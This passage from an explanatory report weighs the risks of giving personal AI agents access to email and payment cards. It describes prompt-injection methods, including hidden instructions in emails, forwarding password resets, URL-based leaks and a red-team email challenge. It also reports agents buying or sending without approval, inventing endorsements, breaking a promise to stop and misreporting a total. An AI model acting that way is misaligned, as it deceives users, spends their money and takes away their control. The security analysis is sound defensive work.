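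In *Import AI 453*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares an agent to a toddler who understands English and is safe with family but is far too gullible to leave with strangers (Clark, 2026). On this view, an agent's past behaviour matters less than who can get a message to it, so letting an agent read an inbox is riskier than letting it read only its user's own notes. The comparison leaves out the benefits of access, such as having an agent manage a calendar.

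Users can also lose trust much faster than they gain it. According to Al Bayan, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton disconnected her email from Instinct after it sent a message in her name without showing it to her first. The message was ordinary, but she had expected the agent to check with her. Captain Compliance quotes her as saying that one unauthorised action can reset trust to zero. Her reaction makes sense if siliconc0w is right, because many successful tasks would then have given her little evidence that the agent would always ask, while a single email was enough to show that it wouldn't.

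### Mowshowitz's rule, and the trouble with it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed OpenClaw in early 2026 and advised people to connect it to nothing they are unwilling to lose to an outside attacker. He thought it obvious that people should withhold bank passwords and credit cards. He also warned that attackers can get in through email, calendars and WhatsApp, and can take control of them.

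Under this rule, users don't need to estimate how likely an attack is, which few could do. But the rule ignores likelihood altogether, and people consider likelihood in other decisions. They type card numbers into unfamiliar shops' websites because theft is uncommon and they expect a refund if it happens. The word "lose" also covers different kinds of harm. If an attacker copies an inbox, the owner still has every message, but the messages are no longer secret, which for some people is worse than losing them.

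Mowshowitz also noted that someone who uses OpenClaw this carefully gives up most of the reason for having it. He answered that the point, for now, was largely to have fun and learn. He seems right about email but too pessimistic about money. An agent can shop with a preloaded $100 card, like the one in Scientific American's example, and its owner can afford to lose the balance, but an agent with an empty inbox can do much less. chaostheory, who gives OpenClaw only accounts of its own, admits that this makes it somewhat less useful. In *Clankers with claws*, the programmer Heinemeier Hansson (2026) was stricter still. He put his agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that held none of his personal data or logins, and then tested how little help it needed. This is a good way to test an agent's abilities, but without information about its owner, an agent can't do much for them.

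In March 2026 Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code Cowork and Codex 6*, still advised people to wait before using personal agents. He expected that it would one day be foolish to go without one, but added, "This is not that point." Until then he recommended coding agents, which worried him less. Anthropic had just given its coding agent, Claude Code, a mode in which software checks each command and stops the risky ones. Mowshowitz intended to run it without isolating it from the rest of his computer, because he had things to do. Like Wang, he accepts some risk once a tool is useful enough, but he also told readers to assume that an agent with control of their computer might do whatever a stranger at the unlocked machine could.

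Later in the year, in *AI 174*, Mowshowitz discussed an AI feature from Mercury, which provides accounts for businesses, that can fill in the details of a wire transfer. He found it scary, at first because of possible errors and then because of prompt injection, and expected the human check to stay for a while. This position is less strict than keeping agents out of bank accounts altogether, although it concerns business accounts and a tool supplied by the account provider. Both pieces came out before Muse and dots. In his original review, he wrote that if he was still giving the same advice a year later, in early 2027, it would be because attacks on AI had spread across the internet and were beating the defences.

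### "Slightly wrong in a boring way"

A user of Product Hunt, a site where people launch new software, defended broad access in a discussion called *How much do you trust AI agents?*. This user's agent had access to email, a calendar, files, a browser and social media. It answered WhatsApp messages for the user and, the user claimed, was posting that very comment. The user argued that people who refuse such access are guarding against a risk that "barely exists in practice", and that the usual failure is an agent being "slightly wrong in a boring way", for example by putting a meeting at the wrong time or making a typo.

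This is probably true of the typical failure, and it fits the Reddit posts that Ma and colleagues studied, but the overall risk can still be large. Suppose an agent makes a $5 mistake every week and a $20,000 mistake once in 20 years. Almost all its mistakes are dull, and together those cost $260 a year, while the rare one costs an average of $1,000 a year.

The user added that catastrophes don't happen to people who set up proper guardrails. The claim is almost impossible to disprove, because its defenders can say that anyone who suffers a catastrophe had the wrong guardrails. The owner of the deleted inbox had told the agent to confirm before acting, and could reasonably have thought that instruction was a proper guardrail. A fair test would need to list which guardrails count as proper before anything goes wrong.

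Ordinary mistakes can also be expensive if nobody notices them. umairnadeem, who runs coding agents most of the day, wrote that the real damage had come from an agent "confidently doing the wrong thing in a way that looked right". People soon notice a meeting scheduled for the wrong time, but they may not notice a wrong account number in a list of contacts until they have sent money to it.

Many people in the discussion were building AI products. They have more experience with agents than most users and more reason to want agents to succeed. Even so, most were more cautious than the user who had connected everything.

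### Where people draw the line

Most of the people in these arguments withhold some access, but they disagree about what to withhold. Wang gave the agent access to his bank but not his email. He said his email program already worked well and he had found OpenClaw's help with email cumbersome, though he might connect it if he found a good enough use. His principle that a permission should be useful enough to justify granting it is sound, because one that adds nothing isn't worth any risk, but it means the bank login needs a benefit too. Withholding email also protected him less than it would protect most people, because the agent could read the login codes in his texts.

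Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, connected it to his website accounts and his home and gave it full access to his main computer, but he did not give it a credit card. The principle behind this choice is hard to see. A card is one of the easiest things to replace, since the issuer can cancel it and send another. Someone who took over the computer could do far more harm, and might even find a shopping site with the card already saved. Perhaps the best defence of withholding the card is that agents make ordinary mistakes, and fewer of those mistakes cost money when the agent has no card.

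mmahemoff made a better case for a different line. One bank account is much like another, so a user can open a second one, send it a daily allowance and let the agent spend that. If the bank freezes it for unusual activity, the main account still works. A new email address is a poor substitute for the old one, because people notice when a message comes from an address they have never seen. mmahemoff considered access to email very risky too, but could see why someone might want it. The principle is to give the agent a substitute wherever a substitute works, and to risk the real account only where it doesn't. This justifies a spare bank account with little in it. It does not justify handing over the login to the main one, because an account is easy to replace and the savings in it are not.

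People who work in security often worry about email for another reason, which is that password resets arrive there. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava names email first for this reason, followed by passwords and payment information. Bhargava co-founded Descope, which sells identity security, so he gains if people worry about this, but password resets do give access to other accounts. His reasoning suggests withholding anything that opens other accounts, which would include Wang's text messages. In *Agentic Email*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) finds the prospect of handing over his email both very appealing and deeply scary.

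On Product Hunt, the most popular principle was reversibility. curtis_swick would let an agent draft emails, summarise documents and schedule meetings, because people can fix its mistakes. They would not let it move money, delete data or write to anyone without a review. umairnadeem thought it was a mistake to put everything personal off limits, because reading a bank account is harmless compared with sending a wire transfer.

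Reversibility is a better guide to what access to give an agent than whether something feels personal, but it needs two corrections. First, the extent of the harm also matters, as Nika, who started the discussion, told curtis_swick. An email with a typo can't be unsent, but the mistake hardly matters. Second, letting an agent read messages can also lead to irreversible harm, because a stolen message can't be made private again, just as a wire transfer can't be undone.

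Another common compromise is to let the agent read freely but require approval before it sends anything. umairnadeem does this for email, and *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) warns against letting Anthropic's Claude send messages without approval. But umairnadeem also complained in the same discussion that people stop reading approval requests within days. If so, requiring approval offers less protection than it appears to.

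These principles mostly lead to the same conclusions about money. If the size of the harm is taken into account, nearly all of them allow giving an agent a spare account with a small balance, and giving it the login to a main bank account is hard to defend under any of them. They lead to different conclusions about letting an agent read the inbox. It seems acceptable under the reversibility principle, but the password resets are a reason against it, and mmahemoff's principle allows it only for someone who would benefit a lot.

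### Which facts would settle the dispute?

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much someone minds doing chores. The rest depend on facts, including how much damage an agent could do. The critics on Hacker News imagine an empty bank account, while the Product Hunt user imagines a badly timed meeting. Since either could happen, a more useful figure is the maximum loss, meaning the most someone could lose by granting a permission, after refunds. For a preloaded $100 card, it is about $100. For an inbox, it depends on what the messages contain and which other accounts can be reset through it, and few people have listed these.

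People also disagree widely about how likely an attack is to work. tsxxst thought it "way easier to phish an AI than a human". In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret, which made him less worried about prompt injection.

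The conditions favoured the agent, however. Its instructions named the file and told it never to reveal the contents in response to an email. It was also told not to reply, so attackers learned little from failed attempts, and after about 500 emails it noted that this looked like a security exercise. Irarrázaval suspected that a less capable model than the one he used, Claude Opus 4.6, would have done worse. *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), from The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the forum, reports that a purpose-built attack succeeded in most laboratory runs against OpenClaw with a different model. The emails also cost Irarrázaval more than $500 in model fees, and Google suspended the agent's Gmail account for three days, which would have locked him out of his main address if the agent had been using it.

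It is also unclear how well users can limit an agent after connecting it. Wang relied partly on taking permissions away. According to Al Bayan, Claire Vo, an Instinct user, disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. When she asked how, the agent replied that it had kept earlier messages to search later. Instinct says in its privacy policy, updated in November, that it stops using and keeping data taken directly from Google Workspace when a user disconnects, unless the law requires otherwise. Data from other services may remain until the user asks the company to delete it. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that the terms of service gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train its models on users' material.

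okinok is unsure who would pay if an account were emptied. If the bank refunds the money, the customer faces some frightening weeks and a lot of phone calls, and Wang's bargain looks much better. If it doesn't, even a small chance of losing the savings could outweigh years of convenient dinner bookings. Much depends on whether the law treats the payment as unauthorised, meaning made without the account holder's authority, which may be harder to argue for someone who chose to give the agent the login.

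## What can go wrong when an agent reads and sends email?

Users disagree more about access to email than about access to money, partly because few other accounts serve so many purposes at once. Fowler calls email "the nerve center of my life". An email account holds years of private messages, including test results, tax papers and family quarrels. It also receives password-reset links for other services, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it.

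A thief who can trick someone's email agent can use password resets to take over that person's other accounts. At an online shop, for example, the thief can enter the victim's email address on the login page and click "forgot password". The shop then emails a link that lets anyone who opens it choose a new password. The thief normally can't read the inbox it goes to, but a tricked agent can forward the email. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email telling his assistant to forward his password reset messages to a new address and then delete them. Deleting them hides what may be the victim's only warning. The thief can then repeat the trick with every account that uses the same address.

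A second login check, such as a code from an app on the user's phone, can stop this, because the link alone won't open the account. Egbon recommends turning on these checks for the user's other accounts. They help much less if the code also arrives by email.

### The lethal trifecta in an inbox

People often assemble the lethal trifecta by accident, by connecting one tool that reads their files and another that browses the web. A full email connection supplies all three parts by itself. The stored messages are private data, the incoming mail is untrusted content, and the agent can send what it finds to anyone. An attacker needs only the user's email address to send the agent instructions. Egbon describes how these can be hidden in white text on a white background or in size-zero type, so that the user sees an ordinary message but the model also reads the instructions.

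Willison lists more than a dozen products in which such an attack had worked by mid-2025, including Operator and Le Chat. Their makers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route attackers used to extract the data. He is much more sceptical of software meant to detect malicious messages. Sellers often say it catches 95% of attacks, but he calls that a failing grade in web security. An attacker can easily send a hundred differently worded emails, and at that rate about five would get past the filter.

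The trifecta describes what an attacker could do, not how often it happens. Researchers found many of these weaknesses before criminals used them, and in February 2026 Fowler had heard of no major breach through an email agent. He warned that this might only mean that attackers hadn't yet tried very hard.

Removing any one part stops this kind of theft, but the user gives up something different each time.

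An agent with an empty inbox has no private data to leak. An attacker could still make it send junk email, but not the user's tax return. The drawback is that the user can't ask it to look things up in old emails, such as a plumber's quote or a booking reference.

**Untrusted content.** If the agent reads only messages from people the user knows, an attacker first has to break into one of their accounts or get one of them to forward something. Google advises people who connect agents to Gmail to avoid having them process emails from unverified sources. Few users could follow that advice and still get much help, because a large part of the job is sorting mail from strangers, including new clients, who are also unverified when they first write.

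Fowler describes someone who keeps an agent from sending data out by giving it read access to email but no internet connection. The agent writes its proposed replies in a plain text file for a person to review, because a formatted message can hide instructions from the reviewer. Fowler admits that this agent is far less capable, since it can't check a train time, accept an invitation or send the reply. A malicious email could still lead the agent to describe a fake invoice as one the user was expecting, and the user might then pay it.

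An agent can leak data without sending email. Willison points out that it can do so by loading an image or opening a web page, because the stolen text can be part of the web address it requests. The text can also be in a link that the user clicks. An agent that can read an inbox and browse freely therefore has the whole trifecta, even if it can't send email. Meta's Sentinel checks each of Muse's actions that would reach the internet, and tries to prevent such leaks without blocking these routes entirely.

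### Messages in the user's name

An agent can also cause harm by sending email when nobody is attacking it. Egbon gives the example of asking Claude to "send HR an email explaining my absence". The request doesn't give the reason, so the agent has to find one in the user's messages or make one up. It could reveal an illness the user wanted to keep private, or give the employer a false excuse. If the agent sends the message without showing it to the user, the user may not catch the mistake before the employer does.

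The best-documented disclosure happened on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the same mistake could happen by email. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Shane Mac, the head of a startup, had two agents on Grok Bot, a service from SpaceXAI. One, called "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other was linked to his company's Slack. He had used a personal agent without trouble since August. Then an employee alerted him to a post in a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills. Mac said the agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and that the Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem.

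Mac's bank connection was read-only, so the agent couldn't have moved any money. It could still reveal what it had read because it had somewhere to post. Someone who grants read access therefore needs to know every place the agent can write to. In email, an agent could cause the same accident by confusing two contacts called Sam.

An agent can also make promises. The technology writer M.G. Siegler lets three agents (Muse, dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet) sort his inbox but turns down every reply they draft, as he explains in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026). He wants to know what the agents are telling people in his name and what he is "signing up for", and he finds reviewing their drafts tedious, though he doesn't think the drafts are bad. Annica Benning, another user in Mint's article, had a different problem. Her Instinct agent booked a restaurant for one evening despite having information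 that she had other plans. She had it cancel and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. The restaurant agreed, so a business that had done nothing wrong bore part of the cost of the mistake.

Siegler's way of working avoids most of these risks, but his agents could still miss a message that needs an answer. They give him a morning summary and a list of messages to reply to. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he became comfortable leaving it to them. He jokes that anyone still waiting for a reply should blame his agent. A missed message is hard for the user to notice because only the sender knows it went unanswered. Siegler thinks the agents are very good at picking out what matters, and he may be right, but he is less likely to catch their mistakes now that he leaves the inbox to them.

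Someone in his position could read a sample of the messages that the agent left out. But even if none of 100 such messages matters, about 3% of all the messages left out could still be important. If the agent leaves out 50 messages a day, that would mean missing one or two important ones every day.

### People who never agreed to take part

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives a group of AI agents their own computers, a shared chat, Google accounts with free use of email, and an open-ended goal, and it publishes the results. Its goals in autumn 2025 included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails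 reached anyone.

The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and it declined twice. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, the agents exaggerated this claim, eventually telling other charities that Heifer had adopted the tool or was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 repeated the false claim even though its memory held both that claim and a correct note of the rejection it had received. The agents also made up player numbers and quotations from teachers for the puzzle game.

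Tekofsky found no sign in the models' written reasoning that they meant to deceive. Their intent makes little difference to Heifer, whose name appeared in endorsements it never gave. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, but they showed the same pattern of made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote seven, all truthful, though it had far fewer chances to go wrong than the Claude models.

These were 2025 models, and current ones are much more capable, so the error rate is a poor guide to today's agents. Two details still matter to someone considering letting an agent send email. In the puzzle-game emails, most of the Claude models were accurate at first and started making factual errors after about five to ten messages, so a user who checked only the first five would have missed the errors. The invented addresses also kept the emails from reaching hundreds of people, whereas a personal agent has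 a real address book.

By Christmas the agents were better at finding real addresses. The goal for December 25, 2025 was "random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 pursued it by thanking famous programmers. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's published logs. The agent found an address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, by opening a version of one of his code changes on GitHub that shows the author's email. It then sent him several paragraphs of praise. It had thanked two other well-known programmers in the previous half hour.

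Pike wrote that he couldn't remember "the last time I was this angry". He objected to the resources that AI consumes and the damage he thinks it does to society. The email was polite and stated openly that an AI system had sent it, so Willison's complaint was different from Tekofsky's. Willison argued that mistakes were bound to happen, and that the real fault was letting agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the message. He thought only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

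Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time. He agreed that the project should have acted sooner and said it had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith also defended watching how agents pursue open-ended goals, which he called valuable and important.

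One unwanted email takes its reader only seconds, as Binksmith rightly says, but sending one now takes almost no effort, so little limits the number. If each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users let it send one needless message a day, and each message took 30 seconds to read, recipients would lose about 21,000 hours a day. Users would not count any of the recipients' lost time when deciding whether to let Muse send email.

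Recipients may also be unable to tell who is responsible for an agent's email. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two such emails on September 2, 2026, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender described itself as a Claude agent with a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it had set up its own mail server without buying a domain or giving a card or phone number, and that receiving servers had accepted six of its seven messages. It complained that websites block AIs whether or not they identify themselves, which rewards hiding. The second sender reported on traps for bots in websites' signup forms.

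A reader asked whether a person might be posing as an autonomous agent. Schneier said that was possible, though both emails read to him like AI writing. The case is therefore weak evidence about what agents do by themselves, but better evidence that even an expert can find out little about whether a person or an agent wrote an email. An agent's message sent from its user's ordinary address would be even harder to identify, because the recipient would assume the user had written it.

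In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, Schneier later compared an agent to a dog that bites someone. He argues that the owner is responsible and can't use the excuse that the dog "went rogue". The comparison doesn't settle whether a personal agent's owner is the company that released it or the person who connected it to their inbox. Fowler puts at least some of the responsibility on the user.

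Letting an agent read email also affects the people who sent it. An inbox consists largely of messages from friends, relatives and doctors, who never agreed to let an AI company store what they wrote. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the company keeps the email Claude retrieves until the user deletes the chat. Anthropic doesn't train its models on data straight from the connection, but if a consumer has allowed training on chats, it may train on Claude's answers, including any details they repeat from an email.

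### What agents may now do with email

AI agents have quickly gained more power over email. Anthropic's earlier documentation, for example, said Claude could read Gmail messages but not create, send or change them. In August 2026, Anthropic let Claude send email. 9to5Google reported that users could choose whether Claude needed their approval, and that without it a reply could go out "sight-unseen". The feature began on paid plans and divided users, as the title of TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* suggests.

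Claude can now send, reply to and forward email, and by default it asks before each of these actions. In Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to decide for themselves can choose Manual mode, or set a tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. Muse and dots have comparable controls.

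Anthropic's *Gmail* lists Claude's tools, which include moving messages to the trash and creating filters. In Willison's imaginary attack, the agent forwards a message and then puts it in the trash, so the approval setting matters a great deal. Claude can't delete email permanently, so a user who notices in time can recover messages it put in the trash by mistake and avoid the scare that the Meta researcher Summer Yue had when OpenClaw deleted her emails. A filter could do longer-lasting harm, because it keeps sorting or hiding new mail after the user has disconnected the agent.

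### What a user can hold back

The simplest limit is an instruction, such as telling the agent not to write to strangers. AI Village gave its agents such an instruction, and Binksmith said at first that they were following it. Willison thought that cutting off the agents' email accounts would be better. He then realised that they could have used their open access to a computer to register for free webmail, so they needed the instruction as well.

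Instructions can also fail completely. Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack* describes two Grok Bot agents that belonged to employees of NewCore, a security company. One employee turned down an agent's offers of regular check-ins four times in an afternoon, and the agent promised to stop. The next morning it tried to open Gmail, Slack and other accounts. The two agents made 31 such attempts in five days. None succeeded, because NewCore's gateway blocks any request that an employee doesn't approve within three minutes. SpaceXAI traced the attempts to a background feature that is on by default. The feature's timer probably kept running despite what the agent had agreed to in the chat. NewCore has an interest in alarming customers, but its case shows why a block outside the agent is more dependable than the agent's promise.

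For Gmail, the firmest block is a permission the user never grants. Google publishes the full list that apps can request, and these are the main ones:

| What Google's permission allows | Read messages | Write drafts | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| View labels and headers | Without the text | No | No |
| View messages and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |
| Manage drafts and send email | Drafts only | Yes | Yes |
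| Read, compose and send | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any Gmail permission that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send email. An agent that "only drafts" in Gmail therefore has the user's permission to send, but its maker has chosen not to use it. The maker can add sending later, as Google did. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* explains how to link agents to Gmail through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. In August 2026, the connection could write drafts and label messages but had no tool for sending, though it requested the permission that covers both drafts and sending. By December, Google had added tools to send, reply and forward.

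Google's own server now also asks the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sending email, if the agent's software can display the request. This is better than a check inside the agent because a hijacked agent can't simply skip it, but the user still has to read what they are approving.

Microsoft has one permission for managing email drafts and another for sending, a developer explains in *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, a discussion on the forum of the email software company Nylas. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a reference page for a version of the drafts permission limited to work and school accounts, confirms that this version doesn't allow sending. It does allow deleting, so an agent with only this permission could still destroy messages. The agent's maker decides which permissions to request, and a user can't swap in a narrower one.

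Gmail users can get real drafts-only access in a clumsier way, by granting only read access, having the agent write its reply in the chat, and pasting it into an email themselves. This takes a few extra seconds per message and prevents the agent from sending anything through Gmail. The user also has to handle every message before it goes out, though they may not read it closely. If the agent can browse the web, it still has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

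An agent that can read email but not draft it can still do most of what Siegler values, including summarizing messages, listing the ones he needs to answer and reminding him who owes him a reply. He has to type his own replies, which he was happy to do. Someone who sends 50 routine confirmations a day would lose much more without drafts.

Giving the agent access only to headers is stricter. It would see each email's sender, time and subject line, but not the message. It could still sort mail by sender, and it wouldn't see password reset links, which are in the message text. But it couldn't summarise emails or find deadlines in them, and it would still see the login codes that some services put in the subject line.

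A separate address for the agent completely protects the user's old messages. It also protects password resets, as long as the user's important accounts keep the old address. Companies now sell inboxes for this purpose. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, describes one that scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Anyone can still write to the agent, so it will receive untrusted content. The inbox also becomes more valuable if the agent uses it to open accounts with shops and airlines, because their password resets will go there.

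The larger drawback is that contacts don't recognise the new address. A message from an unknown sender who claims to be arranging dinner for a friend looks a lot like a scam, and careful people will ignore it. Employers of human assistants usually solve the same problem by introducing the assistant in a message copied to everyone. Users can do that for an agent when they are arranging a single meeting, but it is too much trouble for a quick reply to a neighbour. Forwarding old messages to the agent is less trouble, because a rule can do it. For example, a rule that forwards mail from airlines and hotels would let the agent manage travel without seeing anything from a doctor.

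A good compromise would be to keep only the security messages from the agent and let it read the rest of the inbox. Gmail has no permission that excludes particular senders or labels, so the user has to rely on the agent's software to filter them out or sort the mail before it reaches the agent. A forwarding rule that leaves out messages containing "password" or "code" would hold back many security messages. It would also hold back emails with discount codes, and it would miss a reset email containing only "Click here to get back into your account".

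Moving password resets to another mailbox is more reliable than filtering them. The user can open a second mailbox, never connect it to an agent, and make it the recovery address for the bank, the main email account and any other account whose loss would be serious. Changing each account takes a few minutes, and the user then has two inboxes to watch. The agent can no longer fetch login codes for those accounts, so the user has to be there to enter them. The agent can still read private messages in the original inbox, so the change does little for someone whose main fear is a leak. Codes for less important accounts, such as a restaurant booking site, can keep going to the inbox that the agent reads.

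## What can go wrong with a payment card, and how far do spending limits help?

A payment card is much easier to replace than an inbox, and its bank can refuse any payment that breaks a limit. But a limit only controls how much money leaves the card, where it goes and how often. An agent can still buy the wrong thing, pay too much, order twice, start a subscription, pay a fraudulent seller or expose the card number to a thief. It can also run up a bill for its own computing, which is usually charged to a different card.

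### How agents have lost people money

In the best-known case, the AI agent Operator bought eggs after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest dozen he could have delivered. The user, technology columnist Geoffrey A. Fowler, gave the original account in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Fowler had walked away from his computer when he got a notification of the purchase from his card app. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, dates the purchase to February 7, 2025.

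A columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to search for eggs, and it placed an order that came to $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag made up the other $18.24. An order from a cheaper shop would also have cost at least $20, so the price was less unreasonable than it looks. The more serious mistake was buying the eggs when the columnist had only asked for a search. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, and the company admitted that this safeguard had failed.

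He hadn't given Operator a card either, but he had logged in to his grocery accounts so it could search them, and Instacart had his card on file. A virtual card with a strict limit would have helped only if he had replaced the saved card with it. Operator then reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. He could see the purchase in his card app, which is a good reason to turn on the card company's alerts rather than rely on the agent's report.

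OpenAI promised stricter confirmations, and Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, was sometimes too cautious. When a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it to replace a faulty light bulb, a security monitor blocked a page because the user had never asked to buy a bulb. ChatGPT Wallet's check before each payment protects purchases made through the wallet, but not a card that a shop already has on file.

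An agent can also buy the wrong quantity. In *I read the 107-comment OpenClaw garlic thread*, Winstand retells a Reddit user's story about an OpenClaw agent that had a card and bought the weekly groceries well for about three months, then ordered 40 heads of garlic. Winstand blames a mix-up of units. At a dollar a head, the garlic would cost about $40, which is less than many households spend on a normal week's food. The bank couldn't spot the mistake from the items either, because a shop asking it to approve a payment normally sends only the total.

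An agent can also pay twice. If a checkout page freezes after the payment has gone through, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and start again. Subscriptions are easier to miss than double payments, because the first month is often free and the charge comes later. Operator, however, turned down Instacart's offer of a membership.

A payment to a fraudulent seller can look normal even though no goods arrive. Agents that look for the lowest price may be especially exposed, since a fake shop can offer any price. A thief who gets the card number can do more damage, because the thief chooses the amount. OpenClaw's exposed control pages let strangers reach any stored card details. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* reports that a scan in early 2026 found 923 of these pages without a password.

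### The agent's own bill

OpenClaw is free, but the language model behind it usually isn't. The user opens an account with a company such as Anthropic and pays for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes. Benjamin De Kraker, an OpenClaw user, put $20 into such an account around midnight and found it empty in the morning. OpenClaw had been checking every half hour whether any task was due, which Notebookcheck describes as using an expensive model to work out whether it was daytime yet. Each check sent the model about 120,000 tokens of stored conversation and cost about $0.75, so roughly 25 checks came to $18.75.

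De Kraker lost only $20 because the account held only $20. A prepaid balance that doesn't top itself up works well as a spending limit. Others spent more. Notebookcheck also reports that the German magazine c't spent over $100 in one day of testing, and that some users paid $8 every half hour for their agents to read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports spending more than $400 on Claude in a week, but suggests that a $10-a-month subscription to a cheaper model would handle much of the work.

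Running costs also explain the most quoted figure from an experiment by the British mathematician Hannah Fry. She, an engineer and Brendan Maginnis, who runs the software company Sourcery AI, built an OpenClaw agent called Cass and gave it a real credit card. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes Cass getting through $100 over some paperclips. Denhard and Wagstaffe's *Dr Hannah Fry's AI Agent Experiment* explains that the money went on computing, in an effort to save 50p. A limit on the card would not have helped, because the money wasn't spent through the card.

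OpenClaw users can now make the routine checks much cheaper by changing a setting. Zhang (2026) added an option in *Heartbeat*, a March change to the program's code, to start each check without the old conversation. This cuts a check from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At De Kraker's prices, a night of 25 checks would then cost between 30 and 80 cents. The OpenClaw documentation still lists the setting as optional. According to OpenClaw's reference page, the standard interval between checks is still 30 minutes for most users, and setting it to zero turns the checks off.

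Most users of Muse and dots don't face this risk, because they pay nothing or a fixed subscription. Someone who pays by the token should set a hard limit with the model's provider as well as on any card the agent shops with. The provider's limit also helps if a thief steals the account's access key and runs models at the owner's expense.

### Who issues the card, and who enforces the limit?

An agent can't open a card account because it isn't a legal person, so it can't pass an identity check or owe a debt. The user opens the account, proves their identity and is responsible for spending on the card. If the user's bank offers virtual cards, it has already checked the user's identity and can create a card in its app in about a minute. A specialist card company or wallet provider has to do its own check, usually by asking for a name, address, date of birth and identity number, and then draws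 the money from a bank account or card that the user links. A bank or another licensed company issues the card, even if the app shows only a technology company's name.

The user, or the wallet's software, then creates a card for the agent and sets its limits. When the agent pays, four things happen:

1. The shop sends the card details, the amount and its own identifier to the company that processes its payments.
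2. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, finds the issuer from the card number and passes on the request.
3. The issuer confirms that the card is open and has money behind it, then compares the request with the card's limits.
4. The issuer approves or refuses, usually within a few seconds.

The agent plays no part in the third step. An agent may not follow an instruction to spend no more than $100, but a $100 cap set by the issuer still applies however badly the agent fails. However, an agent that can log in to the card's app may be able to raise the cap or create another card, so it should not have access to that login.

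| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each purchase | One large charge | Any number of smaller ones |
| Cap on each month | Spending beyond the cap that month | The same amount again next month |
| Merchant lock | Charges from any other shop | Anything sold at the chosen shop |
| Expiry date | New charges after that date | Anything before it |
| Single use | Repeat charges and renewals | One bad purchase, up to the cap |

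People often don't say whether a card's "$100 limit" applies to each purchase, each month or the card's lifetime. An agent could spend $1,000 in an afternoon by making ten $100 purchases under a per-purchase limit, or $1,200 in a year under a monthly limit. Only a lifetime limit or a preloaded balance, like the one in Scientific American's example, caps total spending on the card.

If a charge goes over the spending limit, the card issuer normally refuses all of it. Some prepaid cards instead cover part of the charge, and the shop has to collect the rest another way. After a refusal, the agent may try again with a smaller order, a different shop or another card. Trying again can help if the order was only a dollar over, but it can also defeat the purpose of the limit. Telling the agent to stop and report any refused payment helps, and giving it access to only one card is safer still.

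A card with a $100 limit could end up being charged a few dollars more. A shop first asks the issuer to approve an amount and collects the money later, and the final sum can be higher if it includes a tip or groceries sold by weight. Single-use cards also cause trouble with shops that charge separately for each parcel, since the card may close after the first charge. A card locked to the shop, with a cap on the total, works better for these orders.

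The hard part of setting a cap is choosing the amount. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than a quarter of Muse's users had shopped with it and that the average purchase was over $200. A few expensive purchases may have pulled up that average, but a permanent $100 cap would still block a lot of purchases people want to make. Using a new card for each purchase, capped slightly above the expected price, avoids this problem. It takes more effort unless the wallet creates the cards automatically, as Link does for Muse.

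### Payment tokens and signed instructions

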